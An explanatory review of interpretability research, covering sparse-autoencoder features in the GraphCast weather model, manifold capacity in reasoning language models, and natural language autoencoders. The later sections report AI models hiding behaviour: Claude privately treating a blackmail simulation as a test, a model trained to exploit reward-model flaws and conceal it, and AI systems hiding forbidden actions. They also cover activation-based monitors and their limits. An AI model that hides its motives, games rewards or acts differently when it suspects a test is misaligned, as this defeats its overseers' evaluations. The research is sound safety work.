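### Sea ice, seasons and the mesh itself

Over the year, one entry in GraphCast rose and fell with the extent of Arctic sea ice, and another with the extent of Antarctic sea ice. None of GraphCast's inputs or outputs describes ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it. But the inputs that Lam and colleagues list include the time of year, latitude, incoming sunlight and air temperature near the surface. An entry that combined these could follow the average yearly cycle of the ice without containing information about the ice in any particular year. A stricter test would subtract the average cycle and check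 whether the entry still differs between years with a lot of ice and years with little. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they showed only a correlation.

They also trained an SAE on a GraphCast with random weights. Its entries also had daily and yearly rhythms, which must come from the weather data, so a rhythm alone isn't evidence of learning. They compared the 20 most active entries from each network by eye. Those from the random network mainly marked particular regions of the globe, while those from the trained network looked more like weather patterns. The paper doesn't give a cyclone score for the random network, which would have been more informative because that network also receives the winds and pressures that define a cyclone.

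Principal component analysis, a simpler method, can also find weather patterns. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) applied it to the node states around the Sahel in a smaller version of GraphCast. The leading direction followed humidity there and across much of the tropics, though they present this as a preliminary case study.

The activity of some entries in the trained GraphCast depends on the mesh rather than the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call these entries spurious, but point out that nodes with long-range edges might need different representations from the rest. To identify such entries, Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, moved all the weather east or west by up to 270 degrees of longitude and checked whether each entry's activity moved with it or stayed at the same nodes. The activity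 of six entries did not move at any angle they tried.

Setting one of these six entries to zero raised the two-day forecast error by 19% for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa). Removing an entry of similar extent that was tied to land had almost no effect, and many of the other mesh entries also mattered less than the first. An entry can therefore matter to the forecast without having any meteorological meaning. Since the first entry is active at the same nodes whatever the weather, it may act as a label for those nodes that later layers depend on.

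### Making Hurricane Ida stronger

MacMillan and Ouellette tested the cyclone entry by changing it while GraphCast ran. If s is the entry's strength at a node and d is its direction, they replaced the node state h with

h′ = h + γ s d

Setting γ = 0.5 increases the entry by 50%, and γ = −0.5 halves it. Nodes where the entry is inactive stay the same. The ten-day forecast started on 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida began to intensify rapidly, and the change was made at layer 8 in each of its 40 steps.

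Higher values of γ produced stronger winds and lower pressure in the storm, and negative values produced a weaker storm. At γ = 0.5, the storm grew to an unphysical strength. At the other six settings, from −0.5 to 0.1, it roughly kept its path and died out over land. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

Such an edit could, in principle, raise the wind without making the matching change in pressure. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore checked the forecasts against physical laws. One of them, hydrostatic balance, links the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature. Another, conservation of mass, requires air that flows together horizontally to escape up or down. Both largely held. A further check applies to rotating storms:

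g · dZ/dr = v²/r + fv

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the wind speed around the eye, and f reflects the Earth's rotation. If the wind is 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the eye, a 20% increase in wind speed requires the pressure surface to be more than 40% steeper, so an edit that scaled every variable by the same factor would break the balance. In the forecasts with moderate values of γ, wind and pressure changed together as the equation requires.

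The entry therefore affects the whole storm, not just one output. But this doesn't show that the entry itself encodes the balance between wind and pressure. GraphCast's later layers have learned to produce realistic weather, and MacMillan and Ouellette note that these layers may have corrected an unrealistic edit.

Gu and Last used the same SAE to test two other entries, one associated with convection (rising moist air) and one with rotating winds near the surface. In seven rapidly strengthening storms, they set each entry to the level it usually has on days without a storm. This reduced the forecast fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa for convection and 3.0 hPa for rotation, compared with less than 0.1 hPa for control entries that are active about as often worldwide. However, the control is weaker than it appears, because inside the storms the control entries had only about 2%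 of the activity of the convection entries, which left little to remove.

GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast such storms strengthen, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the two entries. With the best setting for each storm, amplifying convection reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, and amplifying rotation reduced it by 42%, but those settings could be chosen only after the outcome was known. When they chose each storm's setting using the other six storms, amplifying convection gave a median error of 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unmodified forecasts, while amplifying rotation gave 2.5 hPa. Adding the average error of the other six storms to the forecast pressure, without changing the model's internal states, gave 2.3 hPa.

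### Three attributes of one storm

An entry that is active in cyclones may represent only their location, or also their strength and how the pressure varies around them. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared all three attributes with every entry in an SAE of the same design, using data on 205 cyclones at 2,115 time steps in 2018 and 2019.

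For position, they calculated the F1 score between the nodes where an entry was active and the area of strong winds around each cyclone. For intensity, they compared the entry's highest strength inside the storm with the storm's lowest pressure, relative to the seasonal average, after rescaling both to a 0-to-1 scale. For pressure structure, they calculated the rank correlation between the entry's strength and low pressure across the area around the storm.

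The best entry had a median F1 of 0.512 for position, close to MacMillan and Ouellette's 0.48, and a median correlation of 0.644 with the pressure structure. It responded best to well-developed storms. Its F1 for Hurricane Dorian reached 0.846 on 1 September 2019 but was low early in the storm, when the cyclone was already on record and the entry was only weakly active.

To measure how widely each attribute is spread over the dictionary, Liu and colleagues calculated an effective feature number. ("Feature" is their term for a dictionary entry.) They turned each entry's agreement with an attribute into a score of zero or more and divided it by the sum of all the entries' scores to get its share, pᵢ. The effective feature number is then

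N = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

Like the effective rank of the ring detectors, N is 4 for four equal scores, but it gives more weight to the strongest entries because it squares the shares. The four best position scores were 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154, and for these four alone N is 3.1.

| Attribute | Effective feature number (3,589 entries) |
|---|---|
| Position | 18.5 |
| Pressure structure | 59.5 |
| Intensity | 703.1 |

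Position is thus concentrated in a small part of the dictionary, while intensity appears to be spread over hundreds of entries. But the intensity score is lenient, because an entry gets credit for being near the right level even if it doesn't rise and fall with the storms' intensity. Suppose three storms have rescaled intensities of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, and an entry peaks at 0.25 in all of them. Its median error is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for an entry that is never active. Liu and colleagues' formula would give it a score of 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4, even though its peak doesn't indicate which storm is strongest. The figure of 703.1 may therefore come mostly from entries that are moderately active in most cyclones.

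Position and pressure structure share a small group of entries. Liu and colleagues took the smaller of each entry's two shares and calculated an effective number of 4.38 for this overlap. Some overlap is expected from the weather alone, because the pressure in a cyclone is lowest near its centre, so an entry active over the storm will often match both. The overlap isn't automatic, though, since two of the four best entries for position correlated negatively with the pressure structure. Liu and colleagues can't say how much of the pattern comes from cyclones, how much from GraphCast and how much from the SAE.

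### Five dictionaries for one layer

The SAE's contribution is a particular concern because dictionaries vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that, for the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the roughly 131,000 entries in one dictionary had a close counterpart in another. SAEs that keep a fixed number of strengths, like GraphCast's, varied more than those trained with a sparsity penalty.

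Liu and colleagues therefore trained five SAEs on layer 8. The best position score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second-best score ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. At least one dictionary therefore had no cyclone entry that stood out as clearly as the one in the first dictionary. In one dictionary, the entry with the best position score didn't have the best pressure-structure score among the top four entries.

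How the attributes were spread over the entries changed less. Among the four best position entries of each dictionary, the effective number of entries was 3.1 to 3.9 for position and 2.6 to 4.0 for intensity, but only 1.2 to 2.9 for pressure structure and 1.4 to 2.9 for the overlap. So each dictionary had several entries related to position, and fewer that combined position with pressure structure. This is a modest test of repeatability, because the effective number for four entries must lie between 1 and 4, and Liu and colleagues chose four after looking at the first dictionary. Still, the result suggests describing GraphCast's representation of a cyclone by how its attributes are spread over a group of entries, since the individual entries depend on the training run.

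*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on 96 SAEs trained on one layer of the language model GPT-2. Entries that rarely reappeared from one SAE to the next still spanned much the same subspace each time, as if each SAE used different axes for the same region. The cyclone entries might behave similarly, but Liu and colleagues didn't match entries or subspaces across their dictionaries. The comparison is also imperfect because the unstable entries in GPT-2 mostly responded to word fragments and punctuation, and removing them did little harm.

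### The storm six hours from now

GraphCast turns the present weather into a forecast for six hours later, and Liu and colleagues looked for this change across its 16 layers. They trained five SAEs on each layer and from each SAE chose the feature whose activity best matched the cyclones' present positions. They then compared that same activity with the cyclones' positions six hours later.

The chosen entries matched the storm's present position at least as well as its later one up to layer 7, and matched the later position better from layer 8 onwards. For pressure structure the change came one layer later, and for intensity there was no clear shift. The result is more convincing because the selection favoured the present: each entry had to be the best match for where the storm already was. The distance involved is also small, since a cyclone moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers 120 kilometres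 in six hours, which is about the distance between neighbouring nodes.

Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, found a similar progression without SAEs. For each layer, they trained an affine map to convert its node states into the form GraphCast's decoder takes as input, then used the decoder to turn the converted states into weather maps. On average, the forecast improved with every layer. Early layers made broad corrections and later ones added finer detail.

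Liu and colleagues changed nothing inside GraphCast, so their results show which entries match a storm's attributes but not whether the forecast depends on those entries. The interventions on Hurricane Ida are evidence that the forecast depends on one entry, but that entry is from a different dictionary. Liu and colleagues also didn't trace how a storm's position gets from one layer to the next, because they trained the SAEs for each layer separately and didn't link entries across layers.

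## Following a concept while a model works

GraphCast makes each six-hour forecast in one pass through its layers. A language model that reasons in writing goes through all its layers again for every token, so a concept can appear, fade and return over hundreds of tokens. Researchers have begun to follow such changes by measuring how clearly a layer separates the values of a known concept at each point in the text, or by training a second model to describe single activation vectors in English.

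### Clouds of vectors

A model's activation vector for "dog" differs slightly from sentence to sentence. Together, these vectors form a cloud, which neuroscientists call a point-cloud manifold. Values such as "true" and "false" form clouds too. To find these clouds, researchers can give a model many logic problems, take its activation vector at the same stage of each solution, and group the vectors by whether the statement at that stage is true.

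If a plane fits between the two clouds, a linear probe can tell them apart. But a plane can fit easily or only just, and probe accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases well. Manifold capacity, a measure that Chung and colleagues introduced in 2018, does. To calculate it, researchers multiply every "false" vector by −1. A plane through the origin separates the original clouds exactly when all the resulting vectors lie on one side of it. In two dimensions, these vectors then fit inside a wedge, and the narrower the wedge, the more room there is to tilt the plane. The formulas are

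N* = average of ‖Π(t)‖²

α = 2 / N*

where t is a random vector, Π(t) is the point of the wedge closest to t, and α is the capacity. N* is roughly the number of random dimensions that researchers would have to keep for a plane still to separate the clouds. For a wedge in two dimensions, it works out as ½ plus the wedge's angle divided by 180 degrees.

| Arrangement | True | False | Wedge | N* | Capacity |
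|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5) | 53° | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| Spread out | (1, 2), (1, −2) | (−1, 2), (−1, −2) | 127° | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| Mixed | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | whole plane | 2 | 1 |

A probe that reads only the first unit makes no errors on either the tight or the spread-out clouds, but the capacity falls from 2.5 for the tight clouds to 1.7 for the spread-out ones. The difference between probe accuracy and capacity matters in real models, where a few hundred vectors in a layer with thousands of units are almost always separable, even with random labels.

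### A pulse before each answer

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) used this measure on Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open-weight model. The model evaluated nested logical expressions with up to 31 operations, such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. It worked through the operations one at a time in a fixed format, writing a header, the logic and then the result. Writing out these steps raised its accuracy on the final answer to 99.2%, from 59% when it had to answer at once, which is barely better than guessing.

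The fixed format let the researchers compare 256 solutions at matching points. In layer 20, the capacity for an operation's result began to rise once the model had written the operation's inputs. It peaked just before the model wrote the result, then quickly fell almost to chance level. When a later operation needed the result, the capacity rose again, though less than before.

Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because the model's activations have to distinguish "True" from "False" for it to write the right one. The second rise is more informative, but the model normally writes the earlier results again at that point, so the rise could also be preparation for writing them. Chun and colleagues therefore told the model to write fifteen asterisks in place of the logic. The capacity for the earlier results still rose, which suggests that the model was using them to compute the new one.

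The researchers found the same pulses when the model read a paragraph about an applicant's age, income and savings and decided whether the person met a set of criteria. The pulses also appeared when Ministral wrote its reasoning about applicants more freely, and when two other models did the logic task. But all these tasks break down into a fixed tree of small decisions, and the study didn't cover open-ended problems or very large models.

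Linear probes, however, stayed above 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations, although the capacity had already collapsed. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model retains a result but keeps it ready for use only when needed, which leaves room for other results. The activations varied along only about ten dimensions throughout, which supports this conclusion. But the capacity for an old result could also fall because the model has started to represent something new. In the table, the "true" and "false" vectors are equally far apart along the first unit in the tight and spread-out arrangements, and only the variation in the second unit has grown.

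The direction that separated true from false also changed from one operation to the next, and between computing a result and reusing it. The directions for an operation's left and right inputs changed little. The model seems to bring each pair of inputs into a standard position before combining them, somewhat as words fill roles in a sentence.

### How context moves a cloud

In the logic problems, the researchers followed a value as the text grew. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, instead changed the context around a word and measured how far its vector moved. They gave models about 1,000 words, first in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and then in prompts about aspects such as the word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. They calculated the displacement by subtracting the word's vector in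 the neutral prompt from its vector in the new one.

The prompt moved different words by different distances and in different directions, and the strongest principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in these displacements. But Hu and colleagues' figures imply that a displacement typically points 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction, while unrelated displacements would be about 90 degrees away. A single steering vector, which moves every word identically, can therefore capture part of the prompt's effect but misses what is specific to each word.

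In the four models for which Hu and colleagues give details, concrete words such as "table" moved in directions closer to the average than abstract words did. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less. The correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, so most of the differences between words remain unexplained.

The pattern carries over from one model to another. If a prompt moves "violin" much as it moves "cello" in the model Qwen2.5-7B, one could predict violin's displacement in Llama from cello's. Hu and colleagues did this for the 20% of words they had held back, using a weighted average over all the other words. Their predictions for Llama, Ministral and Gemma models were clearly better than those from shuffled weights. In a larger set of models, those that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had displacements more like the strongest model's.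 Model size predicted this similarity less well. The prompts were all in English, and the similarity among better models may come from more similar training data.

### Turning a vector into words and back

These geometric methods can follow only concepts that researchers chose in advance. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which doesn't have this limit. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation vector and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of dictionary entries.

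*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe an activation vector, which is inserted where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description. Another copy, the reconstructor, produces a vector from this description alone. The two copies succeed if the new vector is close to the original.

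An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation vector as input. The researchers therefore begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation vectors, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the summaries.

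The main training then needs no summaries. For an activation vector h, the verbalizer writes a description z, and the reconstructor turns it into AR(z). The verbalizer's reward is

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads to the vector (0.8, 0.6), the reward is −0.08, and if another leads to (1, 0), it is −0.8. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions like the first, which has the higher reward, more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to produce vectors closer to the originals. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

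The share of variance explained is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average vector and 1 for a perfect one. It rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised stage to 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, so 20% to 40% of the variation was missing from the descriptions.

The reward doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could have developed a private code in which word order or punctuation carried the information. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The rebuilt vectors were only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

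### From a description to a cause

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka". This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

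The researchers can also edit a description and use the result to steer the model. In one experiment, the instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers took descriptions of one vector from the instructions, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt a vector from each version. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the original made odd answers more common, and adding a random vector had less effect. The edit didn't add any mention of odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making the model more likely to repeat a word.

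This shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in meaning into an effective change in the vector. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, since the difference between "reward" and "penalty" might steer the model even if the verbalizer had invented the reward. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

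### Unstated signs of a test

Before releasing a model, Anthropic places it in simulated situations where it could do harm. The results are less reliable if the model recognises the simulation and behaves better as a result. Sometimes a model writes that it suspects a test, but it could also represent the situation as a test without mentioning it.

In one simulation, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

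To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model look for references to a test in each token's description. They flagged a response if at least one description contained such a reference. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions while coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. It flagged 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

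These percentages depend on the choice of 50 tokens, because false alarms add up. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the method would flag about 5% of responses. The percentages also don't measure how strongly or how often the model represents that it is being tested. The low figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms are rare there, but they could be more common for the programming problems, which have a recognisable format. The verbalizer is itself a language model and might infer from that format that a problem comes from a benchmark, even if the original model hadn't.

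Nobody can directly check whether the model internally treats a prompt as a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this. Adding a direction that represents being tested increased flagged responses on all six evaluations, and subtracting it reduced them. This shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction, but not that the model uses it without this intervention. The researchers also had Claude make test questions more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. Across 11 evaluations, the number of flagged responses fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

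The method can also miss suspicions that appear explicitly in the model's responses. In the blackmail simulation, it flagged fewer responses than a separate grader that checked the text for stated suspicions. Most of the 50 tokens came from other parts of these long responses, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the stated suspicion didn't include it.

### Good reconstructions with invented details

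A description can help rebuild a vector and still be partly false. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. The wrong title probably still moved the rebuilt vector towards Korean history, so the description could receive a higher reward than a vaguer but correct one. The reconstructor can also learn to ignore a false statement, and then the verbalizer isn't penalized for including it.

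Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one statement at a time. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false statements related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. But the results varied too much to tell from the reconstruction error whether any single statement was true. The rate of false statements also stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstructions improved.

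Statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers took both patterns into account when reading the descriptions. However, they could establish these patterns only for statements about the text, which anyone can check, so the patterns may not hold for statements about the model's suspicions or plans.

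They also note that the verbalizer may add its own conclusions, and that there is no way to see which part of the vector led to a given sentence. They add that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to name it even if other methods could detect it.

### Finding a hidden motive

In a more practical test, Anthropic gave an AI agent a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been trained partly on invented documents about flaws in the reward models that companies use to train chatbots, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. It had then learned to exploit these flaws and hide this. To pass, the agent had to discover this common cause of the model's odd behaviour.

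Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with an SAE. The NLA helped agents connect an odd behavior to its cause but did little to help them find more such behaviors. When agents could search the collection containing the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

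The researchers had trained the NLA on ordinary text, but its two halves began as copies of the altered Haiku, so their weights already held traces of the documents. A description that mentions flawed reward models may therefore draw on the verbalizer's weights as well as on the vector it describes. This hardly matters for the agent, since either source reveals the motive, but it matters more for anyone who wants to know what the model represented at that moment.

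### Measurements and monitors

Manifold capacity and NLAs suit different stages of an investigation. To calculate capacity, Chun and colleagues had to know the correct result of every operation and line up 256 solutions. They could compare the resulting number across tokens and layers, but it describes the whole set of solutions and can't show what happened in one of them. An NLA can describe a single vector from one run, and the description can include something researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as Russian, but it may be wrong. Researchers could take an idea from an NLA's descriptions, then collect labelled examples and measure it with manifold capacity.

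Investigations of unexpected behaviour usually start without labels, so text descriptions are attractive for safety work. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a complete account of how networks work, but now prioritises research that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change in their Google DeepMind team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

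One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to them. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

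NLAs also require a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a response becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved in October (*Circuits Updates*, 2026), needs only one linear map per layer, but it returns separate words that somebody still has to interpret.
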